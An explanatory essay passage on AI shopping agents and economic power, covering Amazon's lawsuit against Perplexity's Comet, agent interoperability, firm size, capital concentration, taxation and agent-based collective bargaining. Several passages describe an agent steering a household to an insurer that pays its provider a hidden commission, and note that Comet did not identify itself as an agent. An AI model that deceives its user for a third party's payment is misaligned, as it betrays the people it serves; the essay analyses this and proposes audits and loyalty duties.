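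### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

By then, Perplexity was already fighting Amazon in the same federal court district over whether its assistant, Comet, could use Amazon's site at all. FitzGerald (2026), in *Amazon Seeks to Assert Control over Which AI Agents Can Shop Online*, explains that when Comet buys something, the customer never looks at the site, so Amazon can't show sponsored products, promote Prime memberships or observe how the customer browses. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Perplexity said that agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising.

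Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and its Californian counterpart. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products were not allowed in Amazon's store. Amazon's main complaint was that Comet did not identify itself as an agent, because Amazon could have blocked it if it had. Amazon also said the assistant created security risks for Amazon's customers.

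In March 2026 a district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continued. The law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that, under the ruling, an agent may be breaking the law if it enters an account on a website that prohibits agents from doing so, even with the account holder's permission. The ban never took full effect because the appeals court suspended it while hearing the case.

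On 4 August the Ninth Circuit appeals court overturned the injunction. Judge Milan Smith's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) based the decision on how the assistant works. It runs in the browser on the user's computer, takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions on where to click. Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's. Because the assistant is a tool and the hacking law applies to people and companies, the court concluded that it was the user who "accessed" Amazon. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity get in.

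Judge Smith limited the decision to the meaning of one word on the facts then before the court. It leaves open whether Perplexity might, in other circumstances, control the assistant enough to count as entering. A footnote adds that Amazon can still regulate access through the terms of service its customers accept.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on 10 September the court left it in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. In the latest ruling, reported on 1 December, the district judge threw out part of the amended suit but let Amazon pursue its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger,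 *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

If Amazon eventually wins under the hacking laws, any website could turn away an agent by withdrawing permission, and a start-up that ignored the refusal would risk ruinous legal claims. Only agents whose providers had agreements with the large shops could compare those shops without legal risk. FitzGerald notes that Amazon reserves "sole discretion" to refuse agents that identify themselves, has invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and has a $38 billion cloud contract with OpenAI. Perplexity might therefore follow every rule and still lose to a company with closer ties to Amazon.

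If Amazon wins only on its terms of service, the ruling would do less damage to independent agents, since their developers and users would not face a hacking charge. The effect inside Amazon's shop might be much the same, because Amazon could threaten to close the accounts of customers who used these agents. If Perplexity wins on every claim, an agent may go wherever its user may go, at least in the states the Ninth Circuit covers, but Amazon could still try to detect and block it.

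Amazon's block on Muse shows that a shop can shut out a personal agent without going to court. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Meta declined to remove Amazon from Muse, and that Muse's users then saw a notice saying an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had accepted. Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also accuses Muse of failing to identify itself and of apparently storing customers' login details. Meta said at Muse's launch that whatever users share goes into secure storage, and that the agent can use passwords without seeing them. Amazon's concerns may be genuine, but it also has an interest in protecting its advertising.

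A shop's decision to block agents depends on how many customers it would lose. Suppose Amazon earns $8 when a customer shops on its site directly ($5 from the sale and $3 from advertising) but only $5 when an agent buys for them. If it blocks agents and a quarter of their users go to another shop, it earns 0.75 × $8 = $6 per agent user, which is more than the $5 it would earn by letting agents in. If half of them leave, it earns only $4 and would do better to admit agents. The break-even point is a loss of 37.5%. A shop as dominant as Amazon can block agents for a long time, but a small shop has to admit them almost at once. If customers became so attached to one agent that even Amazon had to admit it, that agent's provider would have become the gateway between customers and shops.

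### Closed and open systems of agents

In a closed system, one company runs the customers' agents and decides which sellers' agents they may deal with, much as Apple decides which apps to allow in its store. In an open one, any agent can contact any other, as any browser can open any public website. A closed system can keep out fraudsters and compensate a customer when an agent makes a mistake. But its owner can charge for entry, and someone whose employer uses another system may have two agents that can't work together to manage their calendar.

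Several choices that look merely technical push the market one way or the other.

| Choice | Tends towards a closed system | Tends towards an open system |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | Private interfaces for approved partners | Public protocols that any developer can use |
| Memory | Stored with the provider in its own format | Stored where the user can move it |
| Identity | A login with the platform | Credentials that many sites accept |
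| Finding sellers | The provider's own directory | Several competing directories |
| Income | Commissions and exclusive partnerships | Fees from users, on terms they can see |

Public protocols already exist, including Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent, but they are useless if the other side refuses to use them. An agent that clicks through ordinary web pages, as Comet does, doesn't need a formal connection, though the site can block it or change the pages. The way agents find sellers also has to be open. The web is open to everyone, but most people still navigate it with one or two search engines, whose owners sell the best positions.

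How to verify identity may be the hardest choice. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to imitate people well enough to flood websites with false accounts, which would give every platform a good reason to demand a login. They describe alternatives such as digital government identities and iris scans to prove that each account belongs to a different human. If none of these is widely adopted, fear of fraud could produce closed systems even if no one planned a monopoly.

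### Remedies

Rules on interoperability (the ability of agents and services from different companies to work together) would directly address platforms' refusal to admit outside agents. FitzGerald compares them to the rules that opened telephone markets in the US and Europe, where the old monopolies had to connect competitors' calls on equal terms. Amazon would have to admit all agents on the terms it gives its partners, and an independent body would certify the agents' security so that Amazon could not use it as an excuse to exclude them. The comparison is good but leaves out that telephone companies were paid for the calls they carried. Shahidi and colleagues warn that platforms may spend too little on keeping their data accurate if outside agents can use it for free, so a workable rule would probably have to set a fair charge.

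Data portability, the right to take one's data to another provider, would reduce the lock-in created by an agent's memory of its user. If the household in the earlier example could export its agent's notes, and the new agent missed only $10 of savings in the first year, the old provider could no longer make its service $100 worse without giving the household a reason to leave. But a complete export would put the family's finances, health worries and passwords in one file, so a fraudster could get them all by tricking the household once.

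Neither rule would stop the hidden commission. Hubbard proposes addressing it with transparency, audits and a duty of loyalty for AI agents that do work similar to that of lawyers and estate agents, who already have such a duty. An auditor could repeat the insurance purchase many times, removing B's commission in half of the runs and changing nothing else. If the agent chose B only when the commission was there, the provider would have broken its duty. The test is harder when policies differ in quality, because the provider can always argue that B pays claims faster. Telling the household about the commission would help less than banning it, since people delegate purchases to avoid reading such details.

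A ban on self-preferencing, which means favouring one's own products over a rival's, deals with a narrower abuse. It would stop Amazon's agent from ranking Amazon's own batteries first without good reason, but it would still let an agent choose insurer B in return for payment, because B is an outside company.

The European Union already has some of these rules in its Digital Markets Act, which applies to very large platforms that the European Commission has designated "gatekeepers". Gatekeepers may not rank their own products above similar ones from rivals. They must let users, and third parties whom users authorise, retrieve the users' data continuously and free of charge. Gatekeepers that make phone operating systems must also give competitors the same access to the phone's features as their own services have. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify what this last duty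 requires of Google, including giving rival AI services access to the Android features that Gemini uses.

The EU's Digital Markets Act lists virtual assistants among the services it can cover, but it normally presumes a service to be a gateway only once it has 45 million monthly users in the EU and 10,000 business users a year. The Commission can designate smaller services after an investigation, but an agent could lock in many of its customers before the rules applied to it. The Act also imposes no general duty of loyalty, and its rules on data access don't clearly oblige a shop to let a rival's agent place an order.

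Von Thun, Hubbard and FitzGerald all write for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, and they favour several of these remedies at once. There is good reason to combine them, because if switching is easy but commissions stay hidden, competition will favour dishonest providers. Suppose an honest provider charges $60 a year and takes no commission, while a competitor offers its agent free and makes the household overpay for insurance by $80. The honest agent is $20 cheaper overall, but the household sees only that one agent charges $60 and the other is free.

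## Firm size and the ownership of capital

A household with an honest agent could still live in an economy that a few people controlled. One company might dominate insurance, construction and baking because its agents coordinated the work better than separate firms could. Or thousands of firms might survive while the same few families owned most of their shares.

### Why firms stop growing

Firms stop growing long before they take over everything, even though their owners always have a reason to expand. Each competitor a firm absorbs leaves fewer to hold its prices down. Hadfield and Koh quote the economist Frank Knight, who wrote in 1933 that the possibility of monopoly gain encourages "continuous and unlimited expansion".

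Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms stop growing because coordination gets harder as they get larger. A firm does a job in-house as long as that costs less than buying it from outside. A manager can follow ten shops closely but a hundred only through reports, so mistakes increase as the firm grows. At some size, the next job costs less to buy from outside.

Staff also have interests of their own. A shop manager may want an easier job or a bigger budget, so the owners have to pay for inspections or bonuses to keep her working in their interest, an expense that a shopkeeper who owns the shop avoids.

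In 1945, Friedrich Hayek argued that a central planning board could not gather the knowledge it would need to run an economy. Much of that knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which lorry is going home half empty, and people can't put some of it into words. A large firm is a planned economy on a smaller scale, so the same difficulty limits its size.

### Whether agents remove the limits

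Managers' limited attention is probably the easiest limit on firm size to remove. Agents exchange information almost instantly, and a company with one good AI manager can run a thousand copies of it. Hadfield and Koh add that each copy's experience can help train all the others, so costs may keep falling as the firm grows. They also describe a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms can merge to combine their capabilities. In that model, once keeping many capabilities in one firm costs little and different markets begin to reward the same ones, the economy switches suddenly from many specialists to a few large firms that work across many industries. These firms would not necessarily have market power, since several of them could compete in each industry.

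Conflicts of interest may also shrink. An agent doesn't dislike work, and a developer can try to train out any tendency to shirk. But the agent's real goals remain hard to inspect, so owners would still have to pay for monitoring. Copies of an agent also share its faults. When a thousand human managers misjudge a new product, some order too much and others too little, but a thousand copies of one agent might all order too much. That could bankrupt a firm that had put everything under one system.

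Hayek's objection is the hardest to remove. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) models it with a chain of cafés. A manager who owns her café's ovens has good reason to learn the neighbourhood's tastes, because she could still use that knowledge if she fell out with the chain. If nobody else can acquire what she knows, the ovens are useless to headquarters without her, and the business creates more value when she owns them. But if an AI system can learn the neighbourhood's tastes from the till records, headquarters can own both the ovens and the knowledge, and profit from coordinating all the cafés.

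For N similar cafés, central ownership is certain to create more value in the model if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Here λ is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, K is the number of cafés whose information headquarters can process, and α is the fraction of the uncoordinated value that the manager could produce without headquarters. With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, λ must be about 6 if headquarters can process information from only 20 cafés, but just over 1.2 is enough if AI lets it process information from all 100.

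Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some knowledge will stay local, because AI systems still struggle with rare cases and some decisions can't wait for a reply from the centre. They expect these exceptions to make up a shrinking part of the economy. A more lasting difficulty might be that till records cover only what a shop has tried to sell. A hundred independent owners will probably try more odd ideas than one headquarters, however much data it has.

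Computers had begun to centralise retailing long before AI agents. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields said, "The manager’s responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan." Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987 so central managers could decide what each store stocked. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest US retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Across the US private sector, the share held by an industry's four largest firms has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s.

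This history fits the theory, and several studies link heavy spending on information technology to rising concentration. But much of the increase in retail concentration came from chains spreading to new places. A national chain that opens in a town with one shop raises national concentration while giving the town more choice.

### Why cheap contracting favours small firms

But agents also make it cheaper to buy from other firms, which tends to make firms smaller. A furniture maker might cut its own table legs for $88 a table plus $12 for managing the work, or buy them for $85 plus $20 for finding a supplier, agreeing terms and checking quality. It cuts its own, because that costs $100 rather than $105. If agents reduce both the management and the contracting cost by three-quarters, the in-house price falls to $91 and the outside price to $90, so it buys from a specialist. If agents instead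 cut management to $1 but contracting only to $10, the prices are $89 and $95, and the furniture maker saves $6 a table by cutting its own legs, up from $5 before.

Expertise can also move from headquarters to local owners. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that if headquarters' knowledge becomes easy to transfer, local owners may be able to do without headquarters. An independent café could rent an agent as good at pricing and supply as any chain's head office. They still expect central control to prevail where one branch's decisions strongly affect the others, but in a business such as hairdressing or plumbing, that effect may well be small.

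Cheap contracting helps small firms only if they can reach their customers. If a gateway took 10% of the price of the table legs, the cost of buying them from outside would rise from $90 to $98.50, and the furniture maker would go back to cutting its own legs.

Small firms can also make their owners very rich. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has predicted one-person companies worth a billion dollars. In an early attempt at automated business in 2025, Anthropic put an AI model in charge of a small shop, and it failed to make a profit. But if Altman is right, an economy could have millions of firms, very few employees and a very rich group of owners.

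### The falling labour share

National income consists of pay for work and income from property, which is mostly capital such as machines, buildings and software. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) estimate that capital's share in developed countries has historically been between 20% and 40%. It has stayed in that range because production needs both capital and labour. A delivery company with ten drivers gains a lot from its tenth van and little from its eleventh. As it adds vans, each one earns less, and drivers can ask for higher pay. If the vans drive themselves, the eleventh is nearly as useful as the tenth because it doesn't need a driver.

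Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how readily firms switch between capital and labour when their relative prices change. In a standard model, the ratio of capital income to labour income is proportional to

(K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where K/L is capital per worker. Start with a capital share of 40% and double the capital per worker. If σ is 0.5, the capital share falls to 25%, so saving by the rich ends up helping workers. If σ is 2, it rises to about 49%, and a hundredfold increase in capital would take it to 87%. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the US economy. They expect AI and robotics to change that.

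Pay can rise even as the labour share falls. If output grew twentyfold while the labour share fell from 60% to 6%, total wages would double. Workers would be better off, but owners would receive 94% of all income.

Workers might also keep a larger share under full automation than this suggests, because some goods are what Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* calls "human-intrinsic". People may want a human priest or a human football team even when machines could do the job. But the labour share then depends on the fraction of total income spent on such goods. If an owner reinvests 90% of her income and spends half of the rest on human services, only 5% of her income reaches workers.

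### Why ownership is more unequal than pay

Nearly everyone can work, and nobody can work more than 24 hours a day. There is no such limit on how much capital a person can own, people can inherit it, and many have none. Trammell and Patel give US Gini coefficients, which measure inequality from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything), of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

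The type of wealth people own also affects how much they gain from automation. Houses make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to building robots or running data centres. Company shares are more likely to gain value, but their ownership is highly concentrated, with a Gini coefficient well over 0.9. In 2022, 42% of Americans held no shares at all. Fast-growing private companies are harder to invest in than public ones, and the proportion of US corporate capital in private firms rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% by the time Trammell and Patel wrote in December 2025.

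Trammell and Patel's essay revises Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to concentrate over the generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, when accumulating capital pushed down returns and raised wages. After full automation, this check on inequality would disappear. If everyone then saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks to their wealth, inequality would settle at a very high level. If the rich continued to save more and earn higher returns, inequality would keep growing.

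New entrepreneurs currently disrupt this process by building fortunes that the old rich don't own. Trammell and Patel expect that to end once the entrepreneurs are AI systems that belong to existing owners of capital. Good investment judgement would also give little advantage, because anyone with the same budget could buy the same advice. The largest fortunes would belong to people who started rich, saved nearly everything, took well-judged risks and stopped their heirs from spending the money.

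### How fast a fortune can outgrow the rest

Take an owner with 1% of all wealth, whose wealth grows 10 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's. Everyone else starts with 99 times as much, so with continuous compounding she holds half of all wealth when

e^(0.1t) = 99

which gives t = ln 99 / 0.1, or about 46 years. Her share reaches only 7% after 20 years and 17% after 30, so the danger would be easy to underestimate for a generation. With a gap of 30 points she reaches half in about 15 years.

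Gaps this large require little more than high returns. If she reinvests 90% of her returns, everyone else reinvests 60%, and capital earns 5% a year, her wealth grows 4.5% a year and theirs grows 3%. With that 1.5-point gap, she needs about 306 years to own half of all wealth. If capital earned 100% a year, the same reinvestment rates would produce a 30-point gap.

Several things could slow or stop her. If she spends an extra 4% of her wealth each year, she reaches half after 77 years instead of 46. A single 40% inheritance tax after 30 years, with the revenue going into everyone else's savings, delays her family by only about six years. To bring the family back to 1%, the tax would have to take 94%. Dividing the estate among three children leaves each less powerful than their mother, at least if they don't act together.

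An annual wealth tax works better, but its effect depends on how the revenue is used. If the tax takes 5% of her wealth each year and everyone else spends the money, her share still reaches half after 92 years. If everyone else invests it, her share approaches half but never reaches it. When the revenue is reinvested, a tax rate of τ limits a fortune that would otherwise grow g points faster than everyone else's to a share of 1 − τ/g, so an 8% tax would limit hers to 20%.

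The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the largest owner always earns higher returns than everyone else. A small fund can put all its money into the ten best start-ups, but an owner with a third of the world's wealth has to buy almost everything, including the mediocre companies. If total wealth grows 5% a year, an owner with 90% of it can keep a lead of 10 percentage points only if her wealth grows 6% while everyone else's shrinks 4%. That could happen if, for example, people without wages had to sell their shares to buy food, but it is much harder to explain by good investing. If her advantage disappeared once she held 10% of the world's wealth, her share would stay at 10%, which could still buy a great deal of influence.

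### The economists' replies

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise the capital share but argues that it need not reach 100%. Labour's share vanishes only if machines can replace people perfectly in every task, or if capital keeps growing without limit relative to labour. The second case requires the return on new capital to stay high enough to attract savings no matter how much capital already exists. A shortage of land or energy could lower that return, and accumulation would then stop with the capital share at perhaps 70% or 80%.

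Rapid progress also makes equipment obsolete. If a chip loses 30% of its value each year because better ones appear, and savers want 3% a year for waiting, new capital has to yield at least 33% a year before anyone adds to the existing stock. Albrecht thinks this is a high return to expect from every future machine. But better chips also give investors more computing for their money, which partly answers his objection. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question.

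Oligarchy doesn't require a capital share of 100%, though Albrecht is right that such an extreme outcome needs extreme assumptions. Suppose the richest 1% receive 35% of capital income and 10% of wages. With a capital share of 35%, they get about 19% of all income. At 80% they get 30%, and at 100% they get 35%. Most of the increase comes before Albrecht's limits take effect. His limits weaken the compounding argument more, because lower returns on capital shrink the gap that differences in saving can produce.

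### Accelerating growth and a head start

An early start can matter more than higher saving if growth itself speeds up. A simple model has a leader and a rival on the same path, with the leader c years ahead. The rival's output is e^(t^n) and the leader's is e^((t+c)^n), where n determines whether growth accelerates. If n is 1, both grow at a constant rate, and the leader always produces e^c times as much. If n is 2, growth keeps accelerating and the ratio becomes e^(2ct + c²), which rises without limit. With a lead of one year, c = 1, the leader's output as a multiple of the rival's is:

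| Years elapsed | Constant growth (n = 1) | Accelerating growth (n = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 20 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 148 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 1,097 |

The rival in the last column reaches every level of output exactly one year after the leader, but the ratio of the leader's output to the rival's keeps rising because output grows by a larger percentage each year. To stop the ratio rising, the rival would have to keep shortening its delay, roughly halving it each time the number of years elapsed doubled.

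MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give reasons to expect very fast growth, at least for a while. A robot that worked almost around the clock could do about five times the hours of a worker who earns $50,000 a year, so they value its work at $250,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to buy and $25,000 a year to run, it would pay for itself in under six months. The owner could then buy a second robot, and the earnings from both could buy two more. But this calculation uses today's wages, which would fall as robots became common, so a return of 200% a year is more plausible for the first million robots than it would be once there were billions.

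Accelerating growth would eventually reach physical limits, but these may be far off. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that solar panels on less than 2% of the world's oceans or deserts could supply a hundred times as much energy as people use today. They worry that authoritarian countries, which can force higher saving and ignore environmental rules, might industrialise faster and gain a decisive advantage over democracies.

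The model has no trade, imitation or foreign investment, all of which can spread the gains. A rival's citizens might buy shares in the leader's companies, and its engineers might copy the leader's machines. But poor countries would have less to offer in return. They have been catching up partly by combining imported machines with cheap labour, and Trammell and Patel expect this to stop working when the machines no longer need workers.

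### The capital singularity

Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) use the economics of information to raise a similar worry in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*. Anyone can copy information for almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Until now, people could earn money by finding insights in public information that others had missed. If AI lets everybody find the same insights, only those with enough capital to act on them will profit. Investors would then pool their money and hand control to a few decision-makers, whose higher returns would attract more money. Vincent and colleagues call the extreme result, in which very few actors or even one hold financial power and information, a "capital singularity".

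Suppose AI systems identify a promising drug in published research. A saver with $2,000 can't pay for clinical trials, but a fund with $2 billion can. If a hundred funds have $2 billion each, they will compete to develop the drug, and a fund with $200 billion has no obvious advantage in this trial. The example gives investors a reason to reach a certain size, but not to keep growing after that. A singularity would require returns to rise with size indefinitely. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that the historical evidence on large and small investors is mixed.

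Money can also be pooled without concentrating its ownership. A pension fund may invest for ten million people who share the profits equally, while a few managers decide how to vote its shares. In that case, the capital singularity would concentrate control but not wealth. The result could still be an oligarchy if the managers used their control politically.

Vincent and colleagues want writers, researchers and other producers of information to negotiate jointly with AI companies over its use. Joint negotiation could give them an income and keep some valuable information away from the largest investors, but it would do little about existing fortunes.

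### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel argue that a global and highly progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Albrecht replies that workers might end up paying it. If savers insist on 5% after tax and the government takes half of all returns, firms have to offer 10% before tax. Nobody will then build a machine that earns 7%. With fewer machines, workers produce less, and their wages fall. A global agreement would stop owners from moving their money abroad, but not from spending it instead of investing it.

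The objection that taxing capital lowers wages is strong while most people live on wages and weaker once they do not. If wages are 60% of national income and the tax lowers them by a tenth, workers lose 6% of national income. If wages are only 10%, they lose 1%. A 20% tax on the 90% that goes to capital would raise 18% of national income, or 12% even if capital income shrank by a third. The government could repay the lost wages many times over, though the tax would slow growth. It would therefore make sense to tax capital lightly early in the transition and more heavily as the labour share falls, provided that the owners have not become too powerful to tax by then.

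The main practical problem is that capital can move. If one country raises its taxes, an investor with equal holdings there and in a second country might put all her new investment in the second. At a return of 5% a year, she would have twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the other after about eight years. At 100% a year, it would take seven months. Other countries can pressure today's tax havens, most of which have small economies, but Trammell and Patel warn that a future haven might attract so much capital that it outgrew the countries trying to punish it.

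Other taxes avoid some of these problems. Nobody can move land abroad, but natural resources account for only about 5% of world income, so taxing them can't offset the concentration of everything else. A flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would not discourage saving, but by Trammell and Patel's own reckoning it would still allow capital ownership to become completely concentrated, even while everybody had money to live on. Taxes on large inheritances probably discourage saving less than taxes on the living, because about half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent had they lived longer.

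### Sharing ownership

Governments could instead spread ownership of the capital itself. Trammell and Patel suggest a payment to every child at birth and rules that make it easier for fast-growing companies to sell shares to the public. Governments could also help small savers pool their money so they could earn the same returns as large investors. AI might help by making private companies easier to value. Better access to investments would narrow the gap in returns, but it would not help people with no savings.

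A public wealth fund would give income from capital to people who own none. If the fund owned 20% of all capital and capital earned 80% of national income, it could pay out 16% of national income in equal dividends. With an average income of $60,000, each person would receive $9,600 a year. But a fund that paid out all its earnings would stop growing. If private owners' wealth grew 10% a year, the fund's share would fall from 20% to about 9% in ten years. To keep its 20% share, the fund would have to reinvest as large a part of its returns as private owners did, and voters would have to accept smaller dividends for decades.

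Individual shares have a similar weakness. Families that needed money would sell their shares to families that didn't, and the sellers' children would start with nothing. Trammell and Patel consider limiting how much of their capital people may spend, which would protect the children but prevent a parent from selling shares to pay for an operation.

Shared ownership also does not settle who controls the companies. If ministers vote the public fund's shares, they gain influence over a fifth of the economy. If each citizen votes a small part of the shares through a personal agent, influence over the votes depends on how concentrated the market for agents is. A provider that serves 70% of households could sway 70% of the fund's votes.

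## Bargaining and collective action through agents

People who own little capital can still have power if they act together. A landlord can easily evict one tenant who refuses a rent increase, but not a thousand. But somebody has to find those thousand tenants, learn what each would accept and hold them to a plan. Agents could do most of this for a few cents, which is probably the best reason to expect an agent economy to disperse power. Landlords will have agents too, though, and can often afford better ones.

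### Why small groups win

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why a small group with large stakes often defeats a large group with small stakes, even when the large group has more to lose in total. If a campaign gets a bad rule repealed, everyone in the group it hurt benefits, including people who did nothing. Each member therefore prefers to leave the work to others, which economists call free-riding. In a small group, one member may gain enough from the repeal to make paying for the whole campaign worthwhile. In a large group, Olson argued, self-interested people contribute only if someone forces them to or gives them something extra for joining.

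Suppose a rule costs a million households $10 each and gives four firms $2 million each. The households lose $10 million and the firms gain $8 million, so the rule wastes $2 million. The four firms can easily coordinate to defend it. To oppose it, a household would have to learn about the rule, find the others and agree on what to do, which might take $15 worth of its time. That is more than the $10 it would save, so the rule survives. If agents cut the cost of organising to $1 per household, each household could come out $9 ahead by helping to defeat the rule.

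The four firms gain almost nothing when organising gets easier, because they could already organise. Holcombe (2018), in *The Coase Theorem, Applied to Markets and Government*, defines political elites as the legislators, lobbyists and business leaders who can bargain easily with one another, while everyone else is left worse off by deals they had no part in. If he is right, technology that makes bargaining easy for everyone helps outsiders most.

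Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, makes the most hopeful version of this argument in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He imagines a factory that wants to increase its emissions near 10,000 residents. Their agents have information about who has a child with asthma and who hardly minds the smoke. The agents form a coalition almost instantly and tell the factory the total price at which the residents would agree. Krier calls this a digital union that could counterbalance concentrated wealth.

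Once a large group has organised, its size can be an advantage. *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001) shows that larger groups are more effective than smaller ones if the burden of lobbying rises steeply enough with each person's effort. It is steep enough if the burden grows with the square of effort. For example, if one hour of campaigning is a burden of 1 unit, a hundred hours is a burden of 10,000. A hundred people who give an hour each bear a total of 100 units, a hundredth of what one person would bear for the same work. But agents don't get tired, and a firm can run a hundred of them for about a hundred times the price of one, so agents could also take away some of the large group's advantage.

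### Free-riding at a dollar a household

Even at $1, a selfish household might not join the campaign. Its dollar saves it $10 only if the campaign would have failed without it, so joining pays only if the chance of that is more than one in ten. Suppose the campaign needs half of the N households, and each of the others is as likely to join as not. This is close to the best case for joining, but the chance that the campaign is exactly one member short is still only about

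1/√(πN/2)

With a million households, the chance that one household's decision to join changes the outcome is roughly 1 in 1,250, so joining is worth $10/1,250, or 0.8 cents. Agents would have to cut the cost of organising from $15 to less than 0.8 cents before self-interest alone would lead a household to join.

People do join campaigns, often out of anger or loyalty. An agent told to save its user money might do the calculation above and stay out, so delegation could make free-riding worse unless users tell their agents which causes they care about.

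Conditional pledges can reduce the problem. A household's agent could promise to pay $1 only if at least 950,000 households make the same pledge. The household then can't waste its dollar on a campaign that fails because too few others joined. If exactly 950,000 households pledge, every pledge is decisive, and any household that withdrew to save $1 would lose $10. At most 50,000 households can free-ride without making the campaign fail.

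The best threshold balances the risk of free-riding against the risk that the campaign fails. If all million households had to pledge, nobody could free-ride, but the campaign would fail if one family forgot to answer. If only 500,000 had to, the other half could benefit without contributing. Each agent would also prefer to be among those that stay out, so it might wait until the last second to see whether others fill the places. And as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out, contributors can't punish free riders by withdrawing without also hurting themselves.

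Researchers have built some of the parts needed for collective action through agents. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) develops ways for AI agents to negotiate and carry out their own contracts, which could make pledges binding. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025) models agents that vote on whether to leave their current coalition for a new one built around a compromise. The paper suggests an extension in which agents vote to leave only if they expect enough others to join the new coalition.

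Economic theory suggests that voluntary bargaining can fail to reach an efficient outcome even when transaction costs are very low. In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, Dixit and Olson (1997) model the decision to take part separately from the bargaining that follows. People who stay out of the bargaining can still enjoy the result, so the outcome can be anything from very wasteful to fully efficient. Very small transaction costs are enough to upset the efficient outcome, and a form of coercion restores it. Excluding free riders doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011) find cases where some people do better by letting others build a shared facility and negotiating access afterwards.

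People cooperate more than this theory predicts. Hong and Lim (2016) tested Dixit and Olson's game in an experiment. The results fell short of full efficiency, but voluntary participation reduced efficiency less than expected, particularly in larger groups. Agents may not cooperate as much as people do.

Firms can have the same difficulty. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models an economy in which each firm's automation harms the others, and only an agreement among all the firms would fully correct this. Such an agreement fails even if negotiation is free, because each firm gains by breaking it. Krier says his 10,000 residents would solve the collective action problem instantly. Their agents could instantly find one another and add up the prices, but whenever the residents had to pay the factory, each would still have an incentive to let others pay.

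### Who has to pay

If the factory needs the consent of Krier's residents, it pays their coalition, which can share the money only among its members. Everyone therefore wants to join, an advantage that the million households may lack. If the factory already has the right to pollute, the residents must pay it to stop, and each would rather let the neighbours pay. The law therefore affects how easily a group can organise as well as who ends up richer.

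Ronald Coase's work on bargaining is famous for a different conclusion, that resources go to their most valuable use whoever holds the legal right at the start, if bargaining costs nothing. This conclusion appears in the standard versions of the Coase theorem that FindLaw collects. In the example of the four firms, the harmful rule disappears whoever holds the right. If the firms need the households' consent, they can offer at most $8 million and the households want at least $10 million, so there is no deal and the firms don't gain at the households' expense.

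If the firms hold the right to the rule, the households have to buy them out. The firms won't accept less than $8 million. The households would pay up to $10 million if organising were free, but it costs them $1 each, which lowers their limit to $9 million. At a price of $8.5 million, each household pays $9.50, including the cost of organising, and is 50 cents better off than under the rule. Each firm receives $2.125 million, more than the rule would have brought. The bargain removes only half of the $2 million waste, because organising costs $1 million, and it moves $8.5 million from a million households to four firms.

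Easier bargaining could even encourage threats. If households can easily raise $8.5 million to pay a firm to drop a harmful rule, the firm has reason to propose another, including one it would not otherwise want.

Krier accepts that the initial allocation of rights determines who gets richer, and he calls that allocation a constitutional choice. He would begin with the rights that existing law gives people and let democratic politics change them. He also concedes that a poor farmer might sell a factory the right to pollute only because he needs the cash.

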